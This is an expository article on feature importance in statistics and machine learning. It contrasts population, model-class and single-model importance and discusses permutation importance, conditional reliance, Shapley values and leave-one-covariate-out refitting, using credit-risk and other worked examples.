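# Variable importance in the population, in a class of models and in one fitted model

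## What can it mean to call a feature important?

Variable importance scores, used in statistics and machine learning, measure how much each input helps to predict an outcome. A hospital can use them to decide which measurements to collect from patients, and an auditor can use them to check whether a credit model relies on race or sex. Different scores often disagree on the same data, and much of that disagreement arises because they measure different things, not because they are estimated badly. A feature's importance can be defined for the population that produced the data, for a whole class of models, or for one fitted model.

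Suppose a bank fits a model to predict which borrowers will default. It uses data on past borrowers' income, postcode and existing debt, and on whether they repaid. People who ask whether postcode is important may mean different things. The officer who must approve the model wants to know how much it relies on postcode, that is, how much worse its predictions would get if someone scrambled the postcodes and left everything else alone. The manager who pays for the postcode data wants to know whether accuracy would fall if the bank rebuilt the model without postcode, or whether income and debt would make up the loss. A researcher who studies lending may not care about the bank's model, and wants to know whether postcode carries information about default, among borrowers at large, that the other inputs lack.

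These questions can have different answers. *One Permutation Is All You Need* (Dorador, 2025) fitted two logistic regressions to the German credit data, a standard benchmark that describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. One regression had a heavy penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, and it kept about two features. Given one high-risk and one low-risk applicant, it ranked the pair correctly about 73% of the time. The other used all twenty features and ranked such pairs correctly 79% of the time. About eighteen features have exactly zero importance in the sparse model, because changing them does not change its predictions. They may still bear on credit risk, and the full model's better score suggests that some of them do.

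### The basic terms

A *feature*, or *variable*, is one of the measured inputs $X_1, \dots, X_p$. The *outcome* $Y$ is the thing to predict, here 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. A *fitted model* is a function $f$, already settled, that turns features into a prediction. A *loss* $L(Y, f(X))$ puts a number on the error of one prediction, for instance the squared error $(Y - f(X))^2$. The average loss over the whole population is the *expected loss*:

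$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))]$$

The average covers all potential borrowers, not only those in the bank's files, so the bank can only estimate it, preferably from borrowers whose data were not used to fit the model.

A *learner* is a procedure that takes a data set and returns a fitted model. Examples are logistic regression and the random forest, which grows many decision trees on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions. The same learner returns a somewhat different model when given a different sample of borrowers. A *model class* is a set of candidate functions fixed in advance, such as all linear models in income, postcode and debt. The class contains both good and bad models, and the learner selects one of them.

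Behind the data stands the *data-generating process*, the unknown mechanism in the world that produces features and outcomes. For prediction, what matters about it is the joint distribution $P$ of $X$ and $Y$. Given $P$ and a loss, there is a best possible prediction function, the *oracle predictor* $f_0$, whose expected loss no other function can beat. Under squared error it is the conditional mean:

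$$f_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$$

For the bank, the oracle's prediction is the true share of defaulters among all people with a given income, postcode and debt. Even the oracle makes errors, because one borrower can default while another with identical features repays. The best prediction function also depends on the loss function. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the aim is to get as many yes-or-no predictions right as possible, the best function predicts a default whenever the true share of defaulters exceeds one half.

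Features are *correlated* when one helps to guess another, as postcode helps to guess income. Correlation causes most of the difficulty in measuring importance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which the outcome equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus a little noise. $X_2$ predicts the outcome very well on its own but adds nothing once $X_1$ is known.

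### Three questions, and what "the true model" means

Dorador separates three notions of importance, which match the bank's three questions.

*Population importance* is how much a feature matters for predicting the outcome under the true distribution of the data, whatever model anyone fits. Its usual measures compare the best possible (oracle) predictor that uses every feature with the best possible predictor that lacks the feature in question. *Model-class importance* concerns models of a given kind. Dorador phrases the question as "how important or replaceable is this feature in a model like this?" The leading example is drop-and-refit importance, or LOCO (leave one covariate out), which refits the model without the feature. *Model-instance importance* is how much one fitted model, held fixed, relies on a feature. The standard tool is permutation importance, which shuffles the feature's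 values across cases and measures the rise in loss.

Dorador phrases the population question in terms of "the true population model", but adds that there may be no single such model. Very different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. This is a problem for identifying one true formula, but much less of a problem for population importance as Williamson and colleagues define it, because their definition summarises the distribution $P$, and there is only one $P$. The lowest expected loss that a given set of features allows is a single number, even if several formulas attain it.

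If features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies of each other, the formulas $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ look different but give the same prediction for every case that can occur. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) count a feature as structurally important only if no function of the other features reproduces the oracle's predictions on the cases that $P$ can produce. Neither copy is structurally important by this definition, because the other can replace it. "The true model" is therefore best read as shorthand for the distribution of the data, not for a formula that somebody fitted, however well it predicts.

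In practice, $P$ is unknown. According to *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), the problem is that earlier work generally analysed a surrogate model and treated that model's importance scores as the truth. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), the analyst first defines the theoretical quantity and uses a surrogate model only to help estimate it.

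### Other names for the same things

Terms for the kinds of importance vary between research groups. Williamson and colleagues call population importance *intrinsic*. In the slides *Inference for model-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson calls a feature's contribution to the predictions of a given algorithm *extrinsic*. Zhao and Williamson (2026) use both terms in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*. Williamson and Feng (2020) use *population* and *algorithmic* instead in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*. In *xplainfi*, a paper on an R package, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) name each kind of importance after its target, which is the data-generating process (DGP), the learner or the model.

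Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the word "reliance" instead of "importance" for their own measures. Other authors had already used "importance" both for inference about the world and for how prediction models work, and Fisher and colleagues study the models. Saying "reliance" is a good habit, because "the model relies on postcode" is much harder to misread than "postcode is important".

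| Source | About the population | In between | About one fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorador | population importance | model class importance | model instance importance |
| Burk and colleagues | DGP importance | learner importance | model importance |
| Zhao and Williamson | intrinsic importance | no separate category | extrinsic importance |
| Williamson and Feng | population importance | no separate category | algorithmic importance |
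| Fisher and colleagues | no term of their own | model class reliance; algorithm reliance | model reliance |

The entries within each outer column mean roughly the same thing, but those in the middle column are not synonyms. Burk and colleagues mean a learner that receives training sets of a given size, so their learner importance can change when the bank doubles its sample. Dorador refers to a class of models, but LOCO requires a learner to do the refitting, so the score depends on which models that learner returns.

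Fisher and colleagues distinguish two measures of importance for a class of models. Their *algorithm reliance* compares a model fitted with the feature to one refitted without it. They point out that this comparison involves two models and so does not measure how much either relies on the feature. Their *model class reliance* is the range of reliance among all models in the class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. That range does not depend on any learning algorithm. If income can stand in for postcode, refitting without postcode makes the bank's predictions only slightly worse, but the range may still be wide, since some good models use postcode heavily and others hardly use it.

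LOCO does not fit clearly into either of the two categories. Zhao and Williamson list it as extrinsic, next to permutation importance. Williamson and colleagues had earlier cited the paper that introduced it, by Lei and colleagues, when listing measures that do not depend on an algorithm. Both placements are defensible. The computed score depends on the learner used for refitting, but it approaches a population quantity if that learner gets close enough to the oracle both with and without the feature.

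### Whose importance, and by which removal method

Importance scores based on loss measure how much the expected loss rises when a feature's information is removed. They differ in whether they measure importance in the population, in a class of models or in one fitted model, which is the subject of the three questions. They also differ in their *removal method*. Ewald and colleagues sort these methods into those that perturb the feature, those that average it out of the model's predictions, and those that refit the model without it.

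The method used to remove a feature can change its importance score even when the target stays the same. The risk officer can shuffle postcodes across all borrowers, which pairs rich neighbourhoods with incomes that seldom occur there, or only among borrowers with similar income and debt, which keeps the combinations realistic. Both scores describe the same fixed model, but the second reflects only the information in postcode that income and debt don't already provide.

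The same holds for the population, where no fitted model is in play. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen construct an example from two independent standard normal features, $Z$ and $W$, and an outcome that is their product plus noise. A further feature $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$, with correlation $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.8$, and with importance in units of explained variance, their definitions give these values:

| Feature | Used alone | Added to all the others | Shapley average |
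|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| $W$ | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| $Q$ | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

The first column is all zeros because the signal is a product, so knowing $Z$ without $W$ does not help predict whether the outcome will be high or low. In the second column, $W$ is indispensable, $Z$ is partly replaceable by its proxy, and $Q$ adds nothing. The Shapley average, a rule from game theory, averages the gain from adding a feature to each subset of the others. It gives $Q$ some credit because $Q$ improves prediction when $W$ is known and $Z$ is not. All three columns correctly describe the same population.

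The two choices are not fully independent, since refitting cannot describe a single fixed model. In practice, analysts often change both at once without noticing. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a random forest on a bike-rental data set of 731 days and 12 features, then scores the features by permutation and by LOCO. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 rank in the top six on both lists, but in different orders. The data scientist cannot tell which feature matters most in the process behind the rentals, partly because the permutation score describes the fitted forest, while the LOCO score describes how well the learner predicts when refitted without a feature.

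### How the distinction arose

The conflict was already visible in 2001, when Breiman, in *Random Forests*, proposed permutation importance. For each tree in the forest, the method shuffles one variable among the cases that the tree did not see in training, and then counts how many more cases the forest misclassifies. On a diabetes data set, variable 2 came out far ahead, followed by variables 8 and 6. Breiman then fitted new forests on selected variables. Variable 2 alone gave an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% for all variables together. Adding variable 6 brought the error down to 26.4%, but adding variable 8 brought it only to 29.4%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two variables, but the figures are clear.)

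Variable 8 looked important under shuffling but was nearly useless when the forest was refitted. Breiman explained that it carried some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables are identical, a forest picks each about equally often, so shuffling either one makes its predictions worse, but a forest that already has one gains nothing from the other. Shuffling and refitting measure different kinds of importance, but Breiman treated the different results as a quirk of variables that depend on each other and didn't name the two kinds.

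The population view has separate roots. van der Laan (2006), in *Statistical Inference for Variable Importance*, objected to the usual practice of learning a predictor and then reading the importance of each variable off the fit. The proposal was to define importance first, as a number that belongs to the population, and then to build the best estimator for that number. One of van der Laan's parameters, as *Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques* records it, is an adjusted difference in mean outcomes:

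$$\mathbb{E}\big\{\mathbb{E}(Y \mid A = a, W) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid A = 0, W)\big\}$$

Here $A$ is the feature of interest and $W$ the others. For the bank, the measure would be the difference in default rates between one postcode and a reference postcode among borrowers with the same income and debt, averaged over all incomes and debts. This is a population quantity but not a loss of accuracy, so even the early population measures did not all measure the same thing. The same paper also cites a population version of $R^2$, the share of variance explained, that Doksum and Samarov published in 1995, before random forests existed.

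Fisher and colleagues added the class of models in 2018, and two years later Williamson and colleagues could still complain that most recent work described features only within a given algorithm. Dorador's three questions date from December 2025. They had forerunners: Burk and colleagues, who made the target of the analysis an option in their software in March 2026, refer to papers from 2023 and 2024 for a similar division. In November 2026 Yasenov and Adams-Cohen wrote the distinction as an equation, with $\psi$ for the population importance, $\phi$ for the importance that the fitted models would show if one could evaluate them on the whole population, and $\hat\phi$ for the estimate an analyst actually obtains:

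$$\psi - \hat\phi = (\psi - \phi) + (\phi - \hat\phi)$$

More test data shrink the second gap but not the first, which comes from the learner and its training data. A bank could test its model on ten million borrowers, report the importance of postcode to four decimal places, and still be far from the population figure.

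## How much does one fitted model rely on a feature?

The bank's risk officer asked how much worse a fitted model would predict if the postcodes were scrambled. Fisher and colleagues define *model reliance* to measure this. It is the population version of permutation importance, and the bank can estimate it by shuffling the postcodes in its own files.

### Switching one feature between cases

Call the feature of interest $X_1$ and all the other features together $X_2$. Draw two borrowers, $a$ and $b$, independently from the population. Keep $b$'s outcome, income and debt, but give $b$ the postcode of $a$. The fitted model $f$ makes a prediction from this mixed record, and the loss compares the prediction with what $b$ really did. The average over all such pairs is the switched loss:

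$$e_{\text{switch}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y^{(b)}, f(X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\big)\big]$$

The borrowed postcode carries no information about $b$, but postcodes as a whole keep their usual distribution. The benchmark is the ordinary expected loss $R(f)$, which Fisher and colleagues write as $e_{\text{orig}}(f)$. Model reliance is the ratio of the two:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

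A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, so the model does not rely on it for accuracy. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles. A value below 1 means, oddly, that the model predicts better with scrambled values than with the real ones. This happens when a model has a relationship backwards, for instance when it treats a feature as raising the outcome although the feature lowers it. Fisher and colleagues show that in many such cases, some other model in the same class ignores the feature and predicts at least as well.

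One can also define reliance as the difference $e_{\text{switch}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f)$, and the choice between difference and ratio affects how models compare. If scrambling raises one model's loss from 1 to 3 and another's from 0.1 to 2.1, the difference is 2 for both, but the ratios are 3 and 21. The ratio makes the more accurate model look far more reliant on the feature.

### Estimating reliance from data

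With $n$ cases in hand, the most thorough estimate of the switched loss gives every case the feature value of every other case:

$$\hat e_{\text{switch}} = \sum_{a \neq b} \frac{L\big(y_b, f(x_{1,a}, x_{2,b})\big)}{n(n-1)}$$

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases, so this *all-pairs* estimator needs $n(n-1)$ predictions, which is slow for large files. The *split-half* estimator needs only $n$ predictions. It cuts the data into two halves and swaps the feature's values between them, case 1 with case $n/2 + 1$, case 2 with case $n/2 + 2$, and so on. Breiman's method corresponds to a single random shuffle of the column.

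A toy example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model predicts that a borrower will miss as many payments as their postcode's risk score. Four borrowers have scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and they missed 1, 1, 5 and 5 payments. Every prediction is off by one, so the ordinary squared loss is 1, and the ratio of switched loss to ordinary loss equals the switched loss.

| How the scores change hands | Estimated reliance |
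|---|---|
| Every borrower gets every other borrower's score | 11.7 |
| First two borrowers trade with the last two | 17 |
| One shuffle that happens to swap neighbours | 1 |

With the unlucky shuffle, the model appears not to use the postcode at all, although the postcode is the only feature it uses. Averaging over all 24 shuffles gives 9, which is still too low because some shuffles leave borrowers with their own scores. Fisher and colleagues leave those pairings out, which makes their all-pairs estimate unbiased. The split-half estimate is also unbiased when the cases are in random order, but it is high here because the borrowers are sorted by score.

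Analysts must also choose which cases to shuffle. For each tree, Breiman used cases left out of that tree's training. Fisher and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently restricted class of models, the estimation error is small for all models at once, so an analyst can use the same data to fit a model and to measure its reliance on a feature. This guarantee weakens as the class grows more flexible, and held-out cases are still safer for a forest or a neural network.

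### Reliance in a linear model

For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2' x_2$ under squared error, Fisher and colleagues give reliance in closed form:

$$MR(f) = 1 + \frac{2}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)} \big\{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_1)\beta_1 - \beta_2' \mathrm{Cov}(X_2, X_1)\beta_1\big\}$$

The expression in braces equals $\beta_1$ times the covariance of $X_1$ with $Y - \beta_2' X_2$, the part of the outcome that the model's other terms leave unexplained. Reliance is therefore high when the model puts a large weight on the feature and the feature covaries strongly with that remainder. If the weight and the covariance have opposite signs, the expression is negative and reliance falls below 1.

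The formula gets simpler if least squares chose the coefficients. The model's errors are then uncorrelated with $X_1$, and the rise in loss is

$$e_{\text{switch}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f) = 2\beta_1^2 \mathrm{Var}(X_1)$$

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves the finite-sample version of the formula. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so it scores 0.167 with a coefficient of 1 and 0.375 with a coefficient of 1.5. Correlation with the other features does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the score only through the fitted coefficient.

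### Shuffling only among similar cases

Free shuffling gives a feature credit for information that the other features also carry. Fisher and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a model that predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth, which tend to rise together. Someone may want to know how much the model relies on what wealth alone reveals. *Conditional model reliance* answers this by switching wealth only between people of the same age:

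$$e_{\text{cond}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X_2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y^{(b)}, f(X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\big) \,\big|\, X_2^{(a)} = X_2^{(b)} = X_2\big], \qquad CMR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{cond}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

If the features are independent, conditional and ordinary reliance are equal. But suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact copies and the model is $f(x) = x_1$. People with the same $X_2$ then also have the same $X_1$, so switching their $X_1$ values changes nothing and conditional reliance is 1, even though the model uses only $X_1$. A conditional score could therefore mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a formula uses race, if the other inputs nearly determine race.

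Conditional reliance is harder to estimate because observations rarely match exactly on the other features. Few borrowers, for example, have the same income and debt. When the other features take few values, an analyst can restrict the switches to matched pairs, or weight each pair by how likely its combination of values is. When the other features are continuous or numerous, Fisher and colleagues predict $X_1$ from them and switch only the residuals, the differences between its actual and predicted values. This works if the residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features.

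That assumption often fails. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, switched residuals between two evenly spread features with a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new points fell outside the range of the data. To avoid this, they use each feature's ranks to convert it to a normal scale, switch residuals there and convert back. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal, which means the original features have a *Gaussian copula*. A conditional score therefore needs a second model to describe the features, and errors in that model affect the score.

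### The dispute over impossible inputs

Researchers have disagreed for almost twenty years about whether to shuffle correlated features freely. According to Hooker and Mentch, Strobl and colleagues reported in 2007 that shuffling in random forests favours features that correlate with others, and proposed conditional shuffling in 2008. Hooker and Mentch attribute the bias to extrapolation. Free shuffling creates records that resemble no real case, and little or no data supports the model's predictions for them. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

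Hooker and Mentch tested this explanation on simulated data with ten features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had weight 1 and feature 9 had weight 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions ranked them by weight. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9.

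A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on feature 1, and feature 2 was correlated with feature 1. For the real records, the forest's predictions followed feature 1. In the empty regions, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree took its prediction from one of the two nearest clusters of data, depending on how the tree happened to divide the space. The forest's predictions there also varied with feature 2, and shuffling put many records in those regions.

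Dorador calls such criticism "undeserved" when the target is a fixed model. Dorador argues that whether other features could replace a feature is irrelevant, because replacing it would produce a different model, and that a measure of direct reliance should therefore ignore correlation.

This answers part of the objection well. Hooker and Mentch judged the scores against the formula that generated the data. By that standard the forest's score for feature 2 is wrong, but the forest does respond to feature 2 in the empty regions, and its score should reflect that. Their simulations show that shuffling features in a flexible model is a poor guide to the process behind the data, but the risk officer didn't ask about that process.

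However, Dorador's argument does not establish which inputs to test the model on. Ewald and colleagues construct an extreme case. The outcome $Y$ and the feature $X_1$ are independent standard normal variables, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. In every case that can occur, the model predicts 0 whatever the value of $X_1$, and its expected squared loss is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ freely raises the loss to 3, which gives a reliance of 3, while conditional shuffling gives a reliance of 1. Both are correct for the inputs they use. Reliance is a property of a model together with a distribution of inputs, so its definition must specify both.

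Dorador's simulations do not test the objection either. They use linear and logistic regressions, and no correlation exceeds 0.3, whereas Hooker and Mentch say the problem arises in flexible models with strongly correlated features.

On real data the distortion can be enormous. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features. Freely shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. House values in these data have a variance of about 84, so giving every area the average value would have produced much smaller errors than the model made on the shuffled records. With their restricted shuffle the score fell to 0.72. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected. (Hooker and Mentch's result for linear models does not cover products of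 features.)

The restricted scores are open to doubt. Borgonovo and colleagues also used *knockoffs*, synthetic copies that imitate the joint distribution of the features, and the zoning feature still scored 54. Both methods aim to keep the data realistic, but their scores for this feature differed by a factor of 75.

Borgonovo and colleagues also repeated Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, but judged the results by a different standard. Hooker and Mentch held that feature 1 should tie with feature 3 because the two have equal weights. Borgonovo and colleagues used the conditional score under the true formula as the ground truth, which gives feature 1 only 0.033, about a fifth of its value with independent features. A linear regression's freely shuffled scores are therefore correct by the 2019 standard but wrong by the 2026 one. Part of the dispute is about which quantity to measure,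 and simulations cannot settle that.

The better choice depends on the inputs the model will receive. If a faulty database join attaches the wrong postcodes to borrowers, the model will receive the kind of mismatched records that free shuffling creates, and the risk officer should want to know its loss on them. If the inputs will stay intact, the model's behaviour on impossible records matters little. Borgonovo and colleagues check for extrapolation by plotting the model's predictions before and after the shuffle. If many shuffled predictions lie far outside the usual range, the score is largely due to extrapolation.

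### The same choice in Shapley attributions

Shapley attributions apply the Shapley average to a single prediction instead of to accuracy, so they need a rule for what the model outputs when only some of the features are given. The *marginal* (or interventional) rule fills in the other features from the population, regardless of the given values. The *conditional* (or observational) rule fills them in from cases that match the given values.

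Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, the two features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, and we want to explain the prediction when both equal 1. The marginal rule gives all the credit to $x_1$. Under the conditional rule, knowing only that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to $\rho$, so $x_2$ receives $\rho/2$ and $x_1$ receives $1 - \rho/2$. With $\rho = 0.9$, these shares are 0.45 and 0.55, although the model does not use $x_2$. Conditioning therefore has opposite effects in the two settings, because conditional shuffling reduces the credit of features that others can stand in for, while conditional Shapley values give credit to features that the model does not use.

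*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. Its linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, and the marginal rule gave it no credit. The conditional rule gave it some credit because it correlates with features the model uses.

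Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the application, and they test this in two settings. In the first, a logistic regression predicted defaults on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, and the aim was to tell applicants which features had counted against them. For each applicant, they set the highest-ranked features to their average values one after another and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal attribution of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean, and the model's score drops by that amount when the feature is set to its average. The test still shows that conditional attributions can lead applicants to try to change features that have no effect on the model's decision.

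The second setting was a search for genes. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia to simulate a drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped.

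They also found that marginal values did about as well as conditional ones when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. Whether the values were "true to the data" thus depended partly on which model they fitted. Even conditional values explain the model's output, so they are informative about genes only as far as the model has captured the genes' effects.

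Marginal Shapley values also depend on predictions at impossible inputs. In the Boston regression of Borgonovo and colleagues, house 63 had a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, yet the property tax rate received a Shapley attribution of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that attribution was about −1,000.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the choice between the marginal and conditional rules, which in general agree only when the features are independent, as one of several that define an attribution method before it is applied to data. Another is the reference point. For the model $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the method of integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference point, gives each feature ½ if the path starts from (0, 0) and gives everything to $x_2$ if it starts from (1,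 0). Both answers are correct, since they explain changes from different starting points. Chen and colleagues tell analysts to choose by purpose, while Sarpong and Commey ask them to report the choice, and they provide a ten-item checklist. Reporting is necessary because the common KernelSHAP program uses the marginal rule by default, while TreeSHAP offers two rules that give different results when features are correlated.

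### One fixed shift instead of random shuffles

With random shuffling, two runs on the same model and data give different scores. Analysts usually average ten or more shuffles, which reduces this variation but does not remove it. Dorador instead proposes a single fixed rearrangement that sorts the feature's values and replaces each one with the value half the list away, wrapping round at the end. This moves every value far from its original rank, whereas a random shuffle leaves some nearby. A faster variant skips the sorting and moves values by half the number of rows.

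Dorador also changes the score itself to the average size of the change in the model's predictions, scaled so that all features' scores sum to one. This score can never be negative. Because it doesn't use the true outcomes, it measures a feature's influence on predictions rather than its contribution to accuracy. A feature can therefore score highly even if the model has learned only noise from it.

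The fixed shift has no random variation for a given model and data set, but it can be biased. Let $\mu$ be the true score, $\tilde I$ the score from the shift, $\hat I_B$ the average of $B$ random shuffles, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single shuffle. Dorador proves that the shift has the lower mean squared error exactly when

$$(\tilde I - \mu)^2 < \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat I_B] - \mu\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

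The shift is more accurate than random shuffling if its squared error is smaller than the squared bias of random shuffling plus the variance that remains after $B$ shuffles. That variance shrinks as $B$ grows. If we define $\mu$ as the average over random shuffles, random shuffling has no bias, so with enough shuffles it becomes more accurate than a shift with any error.

For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shift moves every value by ½, a mean squared change of 0.25. Random shuffling produces 0.167 on average, so the shift inflates the squared-change score by half. For a yes-or-no feature split evenly, the shift doubles the score because every yes becomes a no. Scaling the scores to sum to one removes the inflation only if every feature's score is inflated by the same factor. If a feature has many tied values, the result can also depend on how the program orders the ties.

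In Dorador's 192 simulated scenarios, the shift nevertheless came closer to the true scores. In linear regressions, its scores had an average correlation of 0.953 with the true ones, compared with 0.910 for ten random shuffles, and it took about a quarter of the time. In classification, the correlations were 0.962 and 0.882. Most of the gain may come from how the methods were scored. The random method was scored by the rise in loss, while the shift was scored by the change in predictions, which leaves out the noisy outcomes. The shift itself is probably not the cause, because going from one random shuffle to ten cuts the random variance by a factor of ten but raised the correlation in linear regression only from 0.900 to 0.910.

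Results on the German credit data were mixed. For the logistic regression with all twenty features, scores from the shift had a correlation of 0.875 with the true scores, compared with 0.773 for ten shuffles, but the shift had a larger maximum error on a single feature. The unsorted variant, which takes less computation, had a correlation of 0.900, higher than the version meant to be optimal.

The fixed shift makes scores repeatable, which is valuable in an audit that others must be able to reproduce. It does not reduce the variation that comes from sampling borrowers or refitting the model. It also doesn't help with impossible inputs. A random shuffle moves a value by about a third of the list on average, while the shift moves it by half, so when two features are closely correlated, every shifted record lies far from the real cases.

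### What a score for one model supports

Reliance scores suit questions about a particular model in use. Fisher and colleagues mention using them to find features that need precise measurement and to work out when the model could fail. If a bank's model relies heavily on self-reported income, errors in that field can make its predictions much less accurate. High reliance on a feature that should carry no information, such as an application number, suggests a mistake in the data.

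Scrambling one input alone can understate the damage when several inputs go wrong together. Dorador's *systemic importance* therefore passes each change on to correlated features in proportion to their correlation, and measures how much the predictions change. In data on 2,380 Boston mortgage applicants, a model of debt-to-income ratios that did not use race had zero direct reliance on it, but a systemic importance of 1.1% or 4.2%, depending on how the change in predictions is measured. Dorador reads this as hidden reliance through proxies such as credit scores. As with body mass index in the survey data, it shows that inputs the model uses are correlated with race. The size of the figure depends on the units of the features unless the analyst first puts them on a common scale, because the rule multiplies changes by a correlation rather than a regression slope.

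A feature's score in one model does not show how much the feature matters in the world, because another model with nearly the same accuracy may rely on it far less. The model $x_1 - x_2$ relies on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome, and even a model that predicts as well as possible can ignore a feature that is related to it. In another example from Ewald and colleagues, $X_2$ sets the average of the outcome and $X_1$ sets only how widely the outcome scatters around that average. The best predictor under squared error is $f(x) = x_2$, so its reliance on $X_1$ is exactly 1, which means no reliance. Likewise, a bank's model of average losses would not rely on a feature that separates steady borrowers from erratic ones with the same average loss, although the feature would matter to whoever sets the bank's reserves.

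## How much does a class of models rely on a feature?

The manager who pays for the bank's postcode data cares about the whole class of models that the bank might use. A score for one fitted model is of little use here, because the bank can always fit another. "Importance" has two meanings for a class of models, and analysts often confuse them.

The bank can ask two questions about how much a class of models relies on postcode. The first is whether the class can replace postcode with other features, which the bank can test by refitting without it and comparing losses. The second is how much good models differ in their reliance on postcode. Refitting does not measure this variation, and the bank cannot work out from the variation alone how much the loss would rise without postcode.

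### Refitting without the feature

LOCO runs the same learner twice on the same training data, once with every feature and once without feature $j$, and compares the two fitted models on new cases. If $\hat f$ is the full model and $\hat f_{-j}$ the one without the feature, then

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j})\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, \hat f(X)\big)\big]$$

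where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $j$. Scoring twenty features takes twenty-one fits, which is expensive with a slow learner. Some learners also involve chance, as a random forest does, and then two fits to identical data differ. Burk and colleagues advise averaging over several refits in that case.

Least squares regression shows what the score responds to. Let $R_1^2$ be the share of the variance of $X_1$ that the other features explain linearly. In a large sample, refitting without $X_1$ raises the squared error by

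$$\beta_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1)\,(1 - R_1^2)$$

Shuffling $X_1$ in the same model raises the expected squared error by $2\beta_1^2 \mathrm{Var}(X_1)$. When $X_1$ is independent of the other features, the shuffling score is therefore twice the LOCO score. If $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature and none with the rest, $1 - R_1^2$ is 0.19 and the shuffling score is more than ten times as large. An analyst who attributes this difference to estimation error will be mistaken, because the two scores differ even in the population.

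LOCO gives $X_1$ a score of zero only when the other features determine it completely. Otherwise, the score measures what $X_1$ contributes that they cannot. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* therefore goes too far in claiming that LOCO shows no change when other variables correlate with the one left out. Correlation can still mislead an analyst, though. If two features are near copies, dropping either one barely increases the loss, and the analyst may conclude that the bank can drop both. Leaving out the pair together, a variant known as leave-one-group-out, avoids this mistake.

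The score can also be negative when data is limited. An uninformative feature gives a flexible learner more chances to fit noise, so the model without it may predict better.

### What an interval for LOCO covers

Lei and colleagues, who proposed LOCO in 2018, suggested a test that needs only one pair of fits. For each test case, the analyst subtracts the full model's absolute error from the reduced model's, then applies a nonparametric test to these differences. The result applies only to those two fitted models, because the test doesn't account for the different pair that another sample of past borrowers would have produced.

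The better target for the manager is learner importance, Burk and colleagues' term for the average of LOCO over all training sets of a given size that could be drawn from the population. The bank has only one data set, so it imitates new ones by repeatedly splitting its files. In each of $B$ rounds, it trains both models on most of the cases, tests them on the rest, and records the difference in loss. The estimate is the average of the $B$ differences.

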